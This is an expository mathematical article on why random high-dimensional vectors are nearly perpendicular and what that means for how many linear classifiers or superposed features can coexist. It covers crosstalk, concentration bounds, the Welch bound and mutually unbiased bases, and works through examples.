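# Near-orthogonality of random high-dimensional vectors and the coexistence of many linear classifiers

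## Linear classifiers and what interference between them means

Two directions are orthogonal, or perpendicular, when they meet at a right angle. A space of d dimensions has room for exactly d mutually perpendicular directions, such as two in a plane and three in ordinary space. In an example from Princeton University lecture notes (2016), the angles only have to lie between 88 and 92 degrees. This looser requirement still allows only two directions in a plane and three in ordinary space. With enough dimensions, however, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and far more than d nearly perpendicular directions fit into the space.

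Neural networks and search engines work in high-dimensional spaces because they turn words, images and documents into lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To pick out a property of an input, they often use a linear classifier, a yes-or-no rule that has its own direction in the space. Such a space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, but whether it also has room for a huge number of linear classifiers that work without interfering with one another depends on what "interference" means. People use the word for at least four different things, and near-orthogonality plays a different part in each.

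### Vectors, normals and thresholds

A vector in d dimensions is a list of d numbers. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself. For w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the inner product is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10, and the lengths are 5 and about 2.24. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which here is about 0.89, or an angle of about 27 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are at a right angle.

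Two vectors count as "nearly perpendicular" if the cosine of the angle between them is within a chosen tolerance of zero, usually written ε. In *Quasiorthogonal Dimension*, Kainen and Kůrková call a set of unit vectors (vectors of length one) ε-quasi-orthogonal if the cosine for every pair lies between −ε and ε.

A linear classifier consists of a weight vector and a threshold, and it outputs yes when the inner product of the weight vector with the input exceeds the threshold. With weight vector w and threshold 5, the classifier outputs yes for the input x because the inner product of w and x is 10. The boundary between yes and no consists of the points whose inner product with w is exactly 5. These points form a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in d dimensions, which is a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions.

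The points (−1, 2) and (3, −1) both lie on this boundary. The step from one to the other, (4, −3), has an inner product of zero with w. The same holds for every step along the boundary, so the weight vector is perpendicular to it and is called its normal. The normal determines the boundary's orientation, and the threshold then determines its position. Multiplying both by the same positive number leaves every classification unchanged, so one can scale the normal to length one and compare classifiers by the cosines between their normals.

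### Features, and why each has two vectors

Some classifiers look for a property that a network has itself written into the vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a clean vocabulary for this. A feature is a property of the input that is absent or present to some degree, such as "is in French" or "is about cats". Each feature i has a representation vector aᵢ, and the network's state for a given text is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the degree zᵢ to which the text has the feature. To read the feature back out, a later part of the network takes the inner product of the state with a probe vector bᵢ. Writing ⟨b, a⟩ for an inner product, the result is

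reading of feature i = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩,

where the sum runs over every other feature j. The first term is the wanted signal. The sum is crosstalk, the contribution of other features to a reading meant for this one. Crosstalk can inflate the reading or deflate it, depending on the signs.

A feature's representation vector and its probe vector need not be the same. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a cat feature and a happy feature. With illustrative numbers, let the representation vector for "cat" be (1, 0) and that for "happy" be (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6, so they are far from perpendicular. A happy text about a cat has the state (1.6, 0.8). Probing it with the cat vector gives 1.6, of which 0.6 is crosstalk from "happy". Probing with (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1, because this probe is perpendicular to the happy vector. Garg and colleagues stress that a feature's representation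 vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the *probes* of the other features, but may lie close to their representation vectors.

This trick cannot remove all the crosstalk when there are more features than dimensions. If we add a third feature, "French", with representation vector (0.8, −0.6), the improved cat probe reads 1.25 from a French text that has nothing to do with cats. Other probes would move the crosstalk to other pairs of features, but no choice of three probes in a plane can remove all of it. In superposition, a network represents more recoverable features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions, so the crosstalk can at best be kept small.

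Interference tends to be smaller when few features are active at once. An input is k-sparse if at most k of its features are active. Most texts express only a tiny share of what a text could express, so it is reasonable to treat k as small even when the number of features m is enormous.

### Four kinds of interference

The three vectors from the last example, u = (1, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8) and t = (0.8, −0.6), are enough to show all four. Each has length one. The cosine of the angle between u and v is 0.6, the cosine of the angle between u and t is 0.8, and v and t are exactly perpendicular.

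**Several classifiers can share the same input.** In the early 1990s the company HNC built a text search system called MatchPlus, which Caid, Gallant and colleagues describe in *TIPSTER Phase I Final Report*. Each user's standing query was a vector with a threshold. The system sent an incoming document to every user for whom the inner product of the document and query vectors exceeded the threshold. Adding a user did not change which documents existing users received.

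In the same way, if u, v and t are the normals of three classifiers, the input (2, 1) gives them 2, 2 and 1, and none of these numbers depends on whether the other classifiers exist. A thousand copies of one classifier could coexist, but they would be useless because they would all give the same answer. The cosines between normals affect how strongly the classifiers' answers are correlated. If inputs point evenly in all directions and the thresholds are zero, two classifiers with perpendicular normals agree on half of the inputs. Real inputs are seldom so evenly distributed. If both coordinates of every input are equal, for example, classifiers with the perpendicular normals (1, 0) and (0, 1) always agree.

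An input is a sum of features. A probe for cats should read zero on a cheerful French text that does not mention cats, but the cheerfulness and the French both contribute to the reading.

Near-orthogonality limits how much linear classifiers interfere with each other. Suppose that the network uses u, v and t both as representation vectors and as probes for "cat", "happy" and "French". If a text has only one of the features, the probes for absent features never read above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 classifies every text correctly. The cheerful French text has two features, and its "cat" reading is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which is higher than the reading of 1 for a text only about cats. The interference therefore depends on both the cosines and k, the number of features active at once.

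MatchPlus also had this problem, since its document vectors were sums. Gallant, Caid and colleagues, in *HNC's MatchPlus System*, added the weighted vectors of a document's words and scaled the total to a standard length. The appeal to sparsity also has a precedent outside neural networks. V. Kreinovich, in a commentary for Reliable Computing, represents a patient's many measurable characteristics, such as temperature and blood pressure, in fewer dimensions using nearly perpendicular vectors. This preserves distances between patients because few characteristics are abnormal at the same time.

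A single classifier can learn from P labelled examples by adding each example's vector to its weights if the label is yes and subtracting it if the label is no. Because all the examples share the same weights, each new one shifts the classifier's answers to all the old ones.

Suppose a classifier stores u with the label yes and v with the label no. Its weights are u − v = (0.4, −0.8), and their inner products with u and v are 0.4 and −0.4, so a threshold of zero classifies both correctly. Storing t with the label no subtracts t from the weights, which become (−0.4, −0.2). The inner product with u drops to −0.4, so the classifier now misclassifies u. This interference depends on the cosines between the examples. The sparsity just described does not help, because every stored example stays in the sum, while a text's vector contains only the features that text has.

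Sahlgren's *An Introduction to Random Indexing* explains random indexing, a closely related method for building word vectors. Each document or other context gets a random vector, mostly zeros with a few entries of +1 and −1. Each time a word appears in a context, the program adds the context's vector to the word's vector. The number of dimensions stays the same however much text the program reads, so the vectors for a common word's contexts overlap in the same dimensions.

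**A classifier made for one data point can fire on others.** Engineers can correct a mislabelled photograph by adding a classifier that recognises it and overrides the system's answer. If the classifier also fires on photographs that the system had labelled correctly, it makes new mistakes.

Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, study the use of linear rules to separate one point from the rest of a set. They call a set linearly separable if every point in it has a linear rule that scores it higher than all the others. Suppose a rule scores points by their inner product with a unit vector u and is meant to catch only u. If another point t has inner product 0.8 with u, a threshold of 0.7 catches both points, but raising it to 0.9 excludes t. Linear separability is a weaker condition than near-orthogonality because the other points only have to score lower than the chosen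 one, not close to zero. When the points are nearly orthogonal, a wide range of thresholds will work.

Lengths also matter. If t were twice as long, u would lie on the line between v and t, and no linear classifier could single u out.

### From Hamming's lines to neural networks

The observation behind all this predates its use in machine learning. Richard Hamming remarked in a 1986 textbook that for large enough d there are almost 2ᵈ almost perpendicular lines. The reasoning appears in his lecture slides, in *Hamming on Hamming* (2005). If two vectors each have d entries chosen at random from +1 and −1, their cosine is the average of d random signs, which tends to zero as d grows. There are 2ᵈ such vectors, and almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to any one you fix in advance.

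Taken literally, the remark is too strong, because two of these vectors may differ in a single entry and so point in almost the same direction. Kainen and Kůrková suggest Hamming meant that two vectors picked at random will very probably be nearly perpendicular. It is harder to determine how many vectors can *all* be nearly perpendicular to one another. Rankin in 1955 and Wyner in 1967 had come close to this question in work on packing round caps onto a sphere, though they didn't put it in these terms.

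Robert Hecht-Nielsen, the founder of HNC, came to near-orthogonality through word vectors, before 1991 according to Kainen and Kůrková. HNC's MatchPlus was meant to give related words, such as "car" and "driving", vectors pointing in similar directions, but not unrelated words, such as "car" and "hippopotamus". Gallant and colleagues used about 300 dimensions. At first, the company's staff scored 940 core words by hand against 80 chosen features, on a scale from −5 to +5, and filled the rest of each vector with random numbers. They later tried using random numbers for the whole vector, and Caid and colleagues found that retrieval was 3 to 6 percent better on part of their test collection.

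Ilgen and Rushall's *Recent Advances in HNC's Context Vector Information Retrieval Technology* describes a system in which every word stem starts as a random unit vector. Training pulls together the vectors of words that occur together, while unrelated words keep the near-orthogonality they had by chance. Ilgen and Rushall consider a vocabulary of 50,000 stems. A space of a few hundred dimensions cannot hold that many mutually perpendicular vectors.

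In 1992 Hecht-Nielsen and Kůrková conjectured that, for a fixed tolerance ε, the largest possible quasi-orthogonal set grows exponentially with the dimension. Kainen and Kůrková proved this a year later in *Quasiorthogonal dimension of Euclidean spaces* (1993). They also proved that if the tolerance is small enough for the dimension, the limit is still d, the same as for exactly orthogonal vectors, as it was in the plane with 88 and 92 degrees.

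The idea returned in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an account of how neural networks represent features. Garg and colleagues explain its appeal by noting that a language model seems to need far more concepts than any of its layers has neurons. Luisto, who has surveyed the mathematics of almost orthogonal vectors, likewise attributes the new interest in them to language models. Garg and colleagues ask how many features one layer of d neurons can store if later layers have to read them linearly, which is a question about sums of features. Whether many linear classifiers can share a space also depends on which combinations of answers they can give to the same inputs, how many labels one set of weights can hold, and how reliably a rule can single out one point among a great many.

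## Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

Hamming's argument about vectors of random signs extends to random directions in general. In d dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√d.

A random direction here means one drawn so that all directions are equally likely. The usual method is to draw each coordinate from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and then divide the vector by its length. This works because the vector's probability density before the division depends only on its length, as *High-Dimensional Probability* (Vershynin, 2025) explains. Drawing each coordinate evenly between −1 and 1 would instead favour some directions. In the plane, the resulting points fill a square, and more of them lie towards its corners than towards the middles of its sides, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) points out.

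### The typical cosine

Suppose u is a fixed unit vector and x is a random unit vector, equally likely to point in any direction. Rotating the space changes neither the angle between them nor the distribution of x, so we can assume u = (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine of the angle between u and x is then x₁, the first coordinate of x.

Because x has length one, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. The coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Because x and −x are equally likely, x₁ averages 0. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The same is true if u is also random, since the argument works for every u.

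| Dimension d | Typical cosine, 1/√d | Angle with that cosine | Degrees from perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 54.7° | 35.3° |
| 100 | 0.100 | 84.3° | 5.7° |
| 768 | 0.036 | 87.9° | 2.1° |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 89.1° | 0.9° |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | 89.5° | 0.5° |

The last three rows are the vector sizes of three older language models, the small GPT-2, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and the largest GPT-3. In high dimensions the cosine nearly follows a bell curve, so about two thirds of random pairs are closer to perpendicular than the table shows, and about 95 percent have a cosine within 2/√d of zero.

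The angle between two random vectors averages 90° in every dimension, and its spread around 90° shrinks as the dimension grows. An earlier edition of Vershynin's book gave an average of 45° for the plane. The blog post *The expected angle between two isotropic random vectors* (2021) corrected this with a short proof and a simulation of 100,000 random pairs. The new edition specifies the smaller of the two angles between the lines through the vectors, which does average 45° in the plane.

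The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions has an expected value of zero. Its root-mean-square value, the square root of the average squared cosine, is 1/√d, and its average absolute value is slightly smaller, about 0.8/√d. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) mistakenly gives 1/√d as the expected cosine, crediting the result to Vershynin. The difference matters when cosines are added. In 768 dimensions, where 1/√d is about 0.036, a hundred cosines with that average would add up to 3.6, but a hundred independent cosines that average zero mostly cancel and typically leave a total of about 0.36.

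### How rare larger cosines are

The probability density of the cosine at a value t is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). The points on the unit sphere whose cosine with u is t form a slice at height t along u. This slice is a sphere of radius √(1 − t²) and one dimension lower, so its size is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−2)/2). Because the surface slopes, a thin band around the slice is wider than its height along u by a factor of 1/√(1 − t²). Multiplying by this factor lowers the exponent to (d−3)/2.

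In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so all cosines from −1 to 1 are equally likely and only a tenth of random pairs have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. In 768 dimensions the exponent is 382.5. The slice at height 0.1 is only half a percent smaller in radius than the slice through the centre, but the large exponent reduces the density there to about 2 percent of its peak. More than 99 percent of random pairs have a cosine within 0.1 of zero.

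If u is the north pole, the vectors perpendicular to it form the equator, and in high dimensions nearly all of the sphere's area lies in a thin band around that equator. Bandeira and colleagues compare this to slicing an orange, where the middle slices are the largest. The effect grows exponentially with the dimension. In a flat disc, a central strip has to be almost as wide as the disc to hold 99 percent of the area, but in high dimensions a very thin slab is enough. Any direction can serve as the pole, so nearly all of the area lies near every equator.

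In *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (1997), Ball gives a short proof of how little area lies outside the band. Take the cap of points whose cosine with u is at least ε. Its share of the sphere's area equals the share of the solid ball's volume that lies in the cone between the centre and the cap. If ε is at most 1/√2, this cone fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − ε²) centred at εu. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the cap's share is at most (1 − ε²)^(d/2), which is at most exp(−dε²/2). The cap around −u has the same area, and together they give

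probability that the cosine is at least ε in size ≤ 2·exp(−dε²/2).

For 768 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the bound is 4.3 percent and the true figure is about 0.55 percent. For 100 dimensions and the same ε, the bound is greater than 1 and therefore useless. *Approximation with Random Bases* (Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues, 2015) removes most of the factor of 2 by showing that the rounded part of the cone fits inside half of the smaller ball.

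The bound shrinks rapidly as d or ε grows. Doubling ε to 0.2 in 768 dimensions quadruples the exponent and lowers the bound to less than one in two million. For ε = 0.1 in 12,288 dimensions, the bound is about 4 in 10²⁷. Because these probabilities are so small, one can draw very many random vectors before any two come close to each other, and the next section calculates how many.

### The same bound for random signs

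For Hamming's vectors of random signs, one can prove the bound without any geometry. The cosine of two such vectors x and y is S/d, where S is the sum of d independent random signs, the products xᵢyᵢ. The bound then follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its average. In this case the proof in Bandeira and colleagues' book takes four steps:

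1. For any λ > 0, S is at least dε exactly when exp(λS) is at least exp(λdε). By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a level c with probability at most its average divided by c. The probability is therefore at most the average of exp(λS) divided by exp(λdε).
2. Because the products are independent, the average of exp(λS) is the average for a single product, (e^λ + e^(−λ))/2, raised to the power d.
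3. Comparing the power series term by term shows that (e^λ + e^(−λ))/2 is at most exp(λ²/2). The probability is therefore at most exp(dλ²/2 − λdε).
4. The choice λ = ε makes this as small as possible, namely exp(−dε²/2). The same holds for sums below −dε, which doubles the bound.

Nearly the same steps work if y is any fixed vector and only x has random signs. The Princeton lecture notes, *High Dimensional Geometry, Curse of Dimensionality, Dimension Reduction*, treat this case but give the bound as exp(−dε²), which is too small. In 768 dimensions with ε = 0.1, this formula gives 0.05 percent, less than a tenth of the true probability.

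Random indexing uses vectors whose entries are mostly zeros. Hoeffding's inequality is weak for these vectors because it uses the maximum size of each term but not how often the term is zero. Bandeira and colleagues recommend Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance of the terms. If a fraction p of the entries in each vector is nonzero, the typical cosine is still about 1/√d, but the bound becomes roughly 2·exp(−dε²/(2 + 2ε/(3p))). With a tenth of the entries nonzero, 768 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the bound is 11 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for vectors without zeros.

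### How often two classifiers disagree

Suppose two linear classifiers have a threshold of zero, so that both boundaries pass through the origin, and the inputs are spread evenly over all directions. The classifiers' answers depend only on an input's projection onto the plane containing their normals. In this plane, the boundaries are two lines that cross at θ, the angle between the normals. The classifiers disagree on inputs whose projections fall in two opposite wedges between the lines, each of angle θ. The wedges cover 2θ of the circle's 2π, so the classifiers disagree on a fraction θ/π of the inputs.

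If the answers are written as +1 and −1, their correlation is the fraction of inputs on which the classifiers agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. This is

correlation = 1 − 2θ/π = (2/π)·arcsin(cosine),

a formula that Vershynin calls the Grothendieck identity.

If two classifiers' normals have a cosine of 0.1, the angle between them is 84.3°. The classifiers disagree on 46.8 percent of inputs, and their answers have a correlation of about 0.064. With a cosine of 0.6, as for the "cat" and "happy" vectors in the previous section, they would disagree on only 29.5 percent of inputs, with a correlation of 0.41. For small cosines the correlation is about 0.64 times the cosine, so two random normals in 768 dimensions typically give a correlation of about 0.023 in magnitude. Choosing the normals at random therefore gives classifiers whose answers are almost uncorrelated in pairs, as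 long as the inputs point evenly in all directions.

### A new direction and the span of the others

A direction can be nearly perpendicular to each of many others and still overlap heavily with all of them taken together. If a unit vector v has cosine 0.1 with a unit vector w, then v = 0.1w + √0.99·u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to w. So w accounts for 0.1², or 1 percent, of v's squared length. (Luisto writes 0.9 instead of √0.99 ≈ 0.995 and concludes that w explains 10 percent of v.) A 1 percent share is negligible on its own, but the squared cosines add up over directions that are perpendicular to one another.

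Suppose we draw 10,000 random vectors in 20,000 dimensions, then draw one more. Its cosine with each of the others is typically about 0.007, and the largest of the 10,000 cosines will probably be only about 0.03. The span of the old vectors, which is the set of all vectors we can make by adding multiples of them, almost certainly has 10,000 dimensions. By symmetry, we can rotate the space until this set is spanned by the first 10,000 coordinate axes.

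Projecting the new vector onto the span keeps its first 10,000 coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Each squared coordinate averages 1/20,000, so the squared length of the projection averages 1/2. The projection's length is therefore about 0.71. This length equals the cosine of the angle between the new vector and the span, so the angle is about 45°. The squared length has a standard deviation of 0.005, which keeps the angle within one degree of 45° almost every time.

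Projecting a new vector onto the span of m random vectors in d dimensions preserves, on average, m/d of its squared length, as long as m is no larger than d. In 20,000 dimensions, projecting onto the span of 200 random vectors therefore preserves 1% on average, the same as projecting onto a single vector whose cosine with the new one is 0.1.

A new classifier's normal can therefore be almost perpendicular to each existing normal but much closer to a weighted sum of them. In the example, the best weighted sum is at 45° to the new normal. A classifier with this sum as its normal would agree with the new classifier on 75 percent of evenly spread inputs, while each of the 10,000 old classifiers agrees with the new one on only about half.

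Gorban and colleagues found this contrast while studying neural networks whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the coefficients that combine the hidden units. Slightly fewer than d random vectors are very likely enough to approximate any given vector if the coefficients can be as large as necessary. But large coefficients make the result sensitive to small errors. If the coefficients must stay within fixed limits, even an exponentially large number of random vectors may fail to reproduce a given vector.

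### When some directions are more common than others

Real data usually vary more along some directions than others, which makes large cosines more common. Suppose first that the vectors are centred, so their average is zero. Their covariance matrix Σ describes how the coordinates vary together. With a suitable choice of perpendicular axes, Σ reduces to d variances, one for each axis.

The sum of these variances is the trace, tr Σ, and it equals the average squared length of the vectors. The inner product of two independent vectors is a sum of one term per axis. When one squares this sum, the cross terms between different axes average to zero, so the average squared inner product is the sum of the squared variances, tr(Σ²). Vershynin gives both formulas. Dividing the average squared inner product by the square of the average squared length gives a typical squared cosine of about tr(Σ²)/(tr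 Σ)², an approximation that works well when the vectors' lengths do not vary much. For equal variances this is 1/d, so in the uneven case the place of d goes to the

effective dimension = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²).

For example, suppose that 768-dimensional vectors have a variance of 25 along 68 axes and 1 along the other 700. The trace is 1,700 + 700 = 2,400, and the sum of the squared variances is 42,500 + 700 = 43,200. The effective dimension is 2,400²/43,200, or about 133, so the typical cosine is 0.087, up from 0.036 when all the variances are equal. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, roughly a quarter of pairs have a cosine beyond ±0.1, up from about one pair in 180.

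Uneven inputs also change how often classifiers agree. For example, two classifiers in the plane with perpendicular normals (1, 1) and (1, −1) compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If the inputs follow a centred normal distribution with variance 25 along the first axis and 1 along the second, both results depend mostly on x₁, and the correlation between them is (25 − 1)/(25 + 1), or about 0.92. Using 0.92 in place of the cosine in the arcsine formula gives a correlation of 0.75 between the yes-or-no answers, even though the normals are perpendicular.

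For classifiers with random normals, the effective dimension of the inputs again replaces d. With the 768-dimensional covariance above, the inner products that two such classifiers compute typically have a correlation of about 0.087 in magnitude, and their answers about 0.055. Adding dimensions in which the inputs hardly vary barely reduces the correlation between the classifiers' answers.

The effective dimension determines the average squared cosine, but not how often very large cosines occur. Suppose each vector is equally likely to point in either direction along any of the d coordinate axes. The variances are equal and the average squared cosine is 1/d, as for evenly spread directions, but every pair is either exactly perpendicular or exactly parallel. In 768 dimensions, one pair in 768 is parallel on average, whereas the exponential bound for evenly spread directions would make this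 practically impossible. Such a bound therefore needs a further assumption. Vershynin shows that it is enough for the coordinates to be independent, with mean zero, equal variances and few extreme values.

If the vectors share a nonzero mean μ, the inner product of two independent vectors averages |μ|², and the squared length of each vector averages |μ|² + tr Σ. The cosines therefore cluster around |μ|²/(|μ|² + tr Σ) rather than zero. In the 768-dimensional example, a mean with squared length 600 would centre the cosines at 600/3,000 = 0.2, an angle of about 78°. Adding dimensions does not bring the angle closer to 90° if |μ|² stays the same fraction of the average squared length.

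Luisto finds that the cosines between input vectors are positive on average in many language models, a result discussed in a later section. Subtracting μ from every vector removes this overlap. For a linear classifier with normal w, the subtraction lowers the inner product with every input by ⟨w, μ⟩, so lowering the threshold by the same amount leaves the classifier's answers unchanged.

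## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but a large set is harder to arrange because every pair must have a cosine between −ε and ε. Kainen and Kůrková call the size of the largest such ε-quasi-orthogonal set the quasi-orthogonal dimension of the space. Luisto explains that finding it exactly amounts to packing equal round caps onto a sphere. Mathematicians have solved very few such packing problems, so they have only upper and lower bounds for most dimensions and tolerances.

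The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a d-dimensional space depends on how the tolerance compares with 1/d and 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, these are about 0.0002 and 0.016. With a tolerance below 0.0002, the space holds at most 4,096 directions. At 0.016 it holds about 8.4 million, and at 0.1 at least several hundred million.

### Tolerances below 1/√d

If the tolerance is less than 1/d, at most d directions fit. Suppose instead that d + 1 unit vectors had pairwise cosines all smaller than 1/d in absolute value. The matrix of their cosines, with one row and one column per vector, has ones on the diagonal, and the absolute values of the d other entries in each row add up to less than 1.

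Alon (2009), in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, gives a short argument that the columns of such a matrix are linearly independent. If a nontrivial combination of the columns were zero, it would be zero in the row belonging to the coefficient largest in absolute value. But the diagonal entry in that row contributes the whole of this coefficient, and the other entries together contribute too little to cancel it. The rank of the matrix, which is the number of linearly independent columns, is therefore d + 1. But a matrix of inner products between vectors in d dimensions has rank at most d, so the d + 1 vectors cannot exist.

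Once the tolerance on the cosine reaches 1/d, d + 1 directions fit in d dimensions, one more than when all must be exactly perpendicular. The lines from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners have pairwise cosines of −1/2, and the same construction in d dimensions gives d + 1 directions with pairwise cosines of −1/d. In the plane, each pair is 30° away from perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, each pair of the 769 directions is less than a tenth of a degree away.

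*Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* covers how close to perpendicular d + k vectors in d dimensions can be when k is small and d is large, and gives the exact answer for k = 1, 2, 3, 7 and 23. The solution uses sets of k(k+1)/2 lines in k dimensions that all meet at the same angle, such as the six long diagonals of an icosahedron.

For larger sets, the Welch bound follows from the rank and trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the cosine matrix. For m unit vectors, this matrix has m eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, which is m, and at most d of them are nonzero because the rank is at most d. When d numbers have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least d(m/d)² = m²/d.

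In a symmetric matrix, the squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of all the entries. The diagonal accounts for m of this, which leaves at least m²/d − m for the m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal. Their average square is therefore at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). Since the largest square cannot be below the average,

largest cosine ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

This limit also applies when one vector represents a feature and a different vector probes for it. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove the same bound for the inner products between probes and the representation vectors of other features, provided each probe's inner product with its own feature's vector is exactly 1.

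Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, turn the inequality around to limit the number of vectors. For a tolerance below 1/√d, the limit is

m ≤ d(1 − ε²)/(1 − dε²).

If ε is at most 1/√(2d), fewer than 2d directions fit. For example, ε = 0.01 requires every pair of directions to be within about 0.6° of perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, at most 831 such directions fit, only 63 more than in an orthonormal basis (a set of d mutually perpendicular unit vectors).

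Luisto bounds the same number from above by comparing the area of the sphere with the area of the caps around the vectors, and gets 3 × 10¹¹⁸. This bound is loose because equal caps leave most of a high-dimensional sphere uncovered, however they are packed. Even at ε = 0, where the maximum is 768, it gives about 7 × 10¹¹⁶.

As m grows, the Welch bound approaches 1/√d but never exceeds it, so it places no limit on the number of directions when the tolerance is at least 1/√d.

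### Structured sets near 1/√d

At a tolerance of 1/√d, some spaces hold about d²/2 directions. The construction combines several orthonormal bases that are mutually unbiased, meaning that every vector in one basis has a cosine of ±1/√d with every vector in the others.

Four dimensions can contain three mutually unbiased bases. The first is the set of coordinate axes. The second consists of ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1). The third consists of ½(−1, 1, 1, 1) and the three vectors with the minus sign in a different position. Together they give 12 lines, any two of which meet at 60° or 90°.

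Boykin, Sitharam and colleagues (2005) show in *Real Mutually Unbiased Bases* that a real space of d dimensions has at most d/2 + 1 mutually unbiased bases. From each basis they construct d − 1 symmetric matrices, all perpendicular to one another and to the identity matrix. The symmetric matrices form a space of d(d+1)/2 dimensions, so k bases must satisfy k(d − 1) + 1 ≤ d(d+1)/2, which simplifies to k ≤ d/2 + 1.

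When d is a power of 4, error-correcting codes reach this limit. If one basis is the set of coordinate axes, every entry of every other vector must be ±1/√d, so each of these vectors can be written as a string of d signs. Two vectors whose strings differ in h places have cosine 1 − 2h/d. A Kerdock code contains d² strings, and any two of them differ in d/2, (d ± √d)/2 or all d places, so the cosines are 0, ±1/√d and −1. A cosine of −1 means the two vectors are opposites and lie on the same line. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008) shows that codes with these distances correspond one to one to sets of d/2 + 1 mutually unbiased bases.

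Because 4,096 is 4⁶, a 4,096-dimensional space has 2,049 such bases. They contain 8,392,704 directions with pairwise cosines of at most 1/64. The Welch bound for this many directions is 0.015621 and 1/64 is 0.015625, so the largest cosine could hardly be smaller.

Boykin and colleagues show that a space of dimension d > 2 has no pair of mutually unbiased bases unless d is divisible by 4, and has at most two such bases if d is divisible by 4 but not a square. According to *Mutually Unbiased Bases in Composite Dimensions* (2024), it is still unknown whether any dimension other than a power of 4 allows d/2 + 1 of them. The choice of initial vectors can also limit how many more can be added. Boykin and colleagues construct a small set of sign vectors to which no other vector can be added at the required cosine, although much larger sets exist in some of the same dimensions.

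Since 768 is not a square, a 768-dimensional space has at most two mutually unbiased bases, or 1,536 directions. We can build a larger set by splitting the 768 coordinates into three blocks of 256. Because 256 is a power of 4, a 256-dimensional space has 129 mutually unbiased bases, which contain 33,024 directions with cosines of at most 1/16. Placing one copy of this set in each block gives 99,072 directions in 768 dimensions. Vectors in different blocks are exactly perpendicular, so the cosines are still at most 1/16, or 0.0625.

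Kainen and Kůrková describe a simpler design for larger tolerances, using vectors that are mostly zeros, like those in random indexing. In 1,000 dimensions, for example, each vector could have ten nonzero entries, each +1 or −1. If two vectors share at most two nonzero positions, their cosine is at most 2/10. Twelve vectors with different sign patterns can also use the same ten positions without exceeding this limit.

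This design gives an estimated 16.6 million directions. The estimate uses a formula that is exact only in the limit of large d, and at 1,000 dimensions the estimate is an upper bound for the design. An explicit construction comes fairly close. It divides 970 of the coordinates into ten blocks of 97 and uses a polynomial of degree at most 2, calculated modulo 97, to pick one position in each block. Two different polynomials pick the same position in at most two blocks. There are 97³ of these polynomials, and with twelve sign patterns each they give nearly 11 million directions.

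### Exponential growth at a fixed tolerance

For a fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The proof builds a set of unit vectors one at a time, adding any vector whose cosines with all the earlier ones are within the tolerance, until none are left.

At that point every unit vector has a cosine larger than ε, in size, with some member of the set (or is itself a member). It therefore lies in one of the two opposite caps around that member, and the m pairs of caps cover the whole sphere. By the tail bound for a single pair of vectors, each pair of caps covers at most a fraction 2·exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere. There must be enough of them to cover all of it, so

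m ≥ ½·exp(dε²/2).

Kainen and Kůrková give the bound without the factor of ½. Their proof counts one cap per vector, which would allow the set to contain opposite vectors, but Gorban and colleagues' sharper estimate of a cap's area recovers most of the missing factor.

The same growth occurs among Hamming's vectors of random signs. With a tolerance of 0.2, Kainen and Kůrková divide the 2ᵈ sign vectors into about 2^(0.97d) sets of about 2^(0.03d) vectors each, in which every pair is nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, each set contains roughly half a billion vectors.

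The greedy construction shows that large sets of nearly perpendicular vectors exist, but it doesn't make them easy to find. Random vectors are easy to generate, and a second bound gives a number that can all be nearly perpendicular to one another. A set of m random vectors has fewer than m²/2 pairs, and each pair has a probability of at most 2·exp(−dε²/2) of exceeding the tolerance. The probability that at least one pair exceeds it is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is less than m²·exp(−dε²/2). If m is at most exp(dε²/4), the probability is less than 1, so at least one set of m vectors has every pair within the tolerance.

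Garg and colleagues prove this for vectors of random signs and account for the risk of failure. To succeed with 99 percent probability, a draw must contain a tenth as many vectors, and failures soon become common above that size. Gorban and colleagues stress that large quasi-orthogonal sets are therefore typical of high-dimensional spaces, not merely possible.

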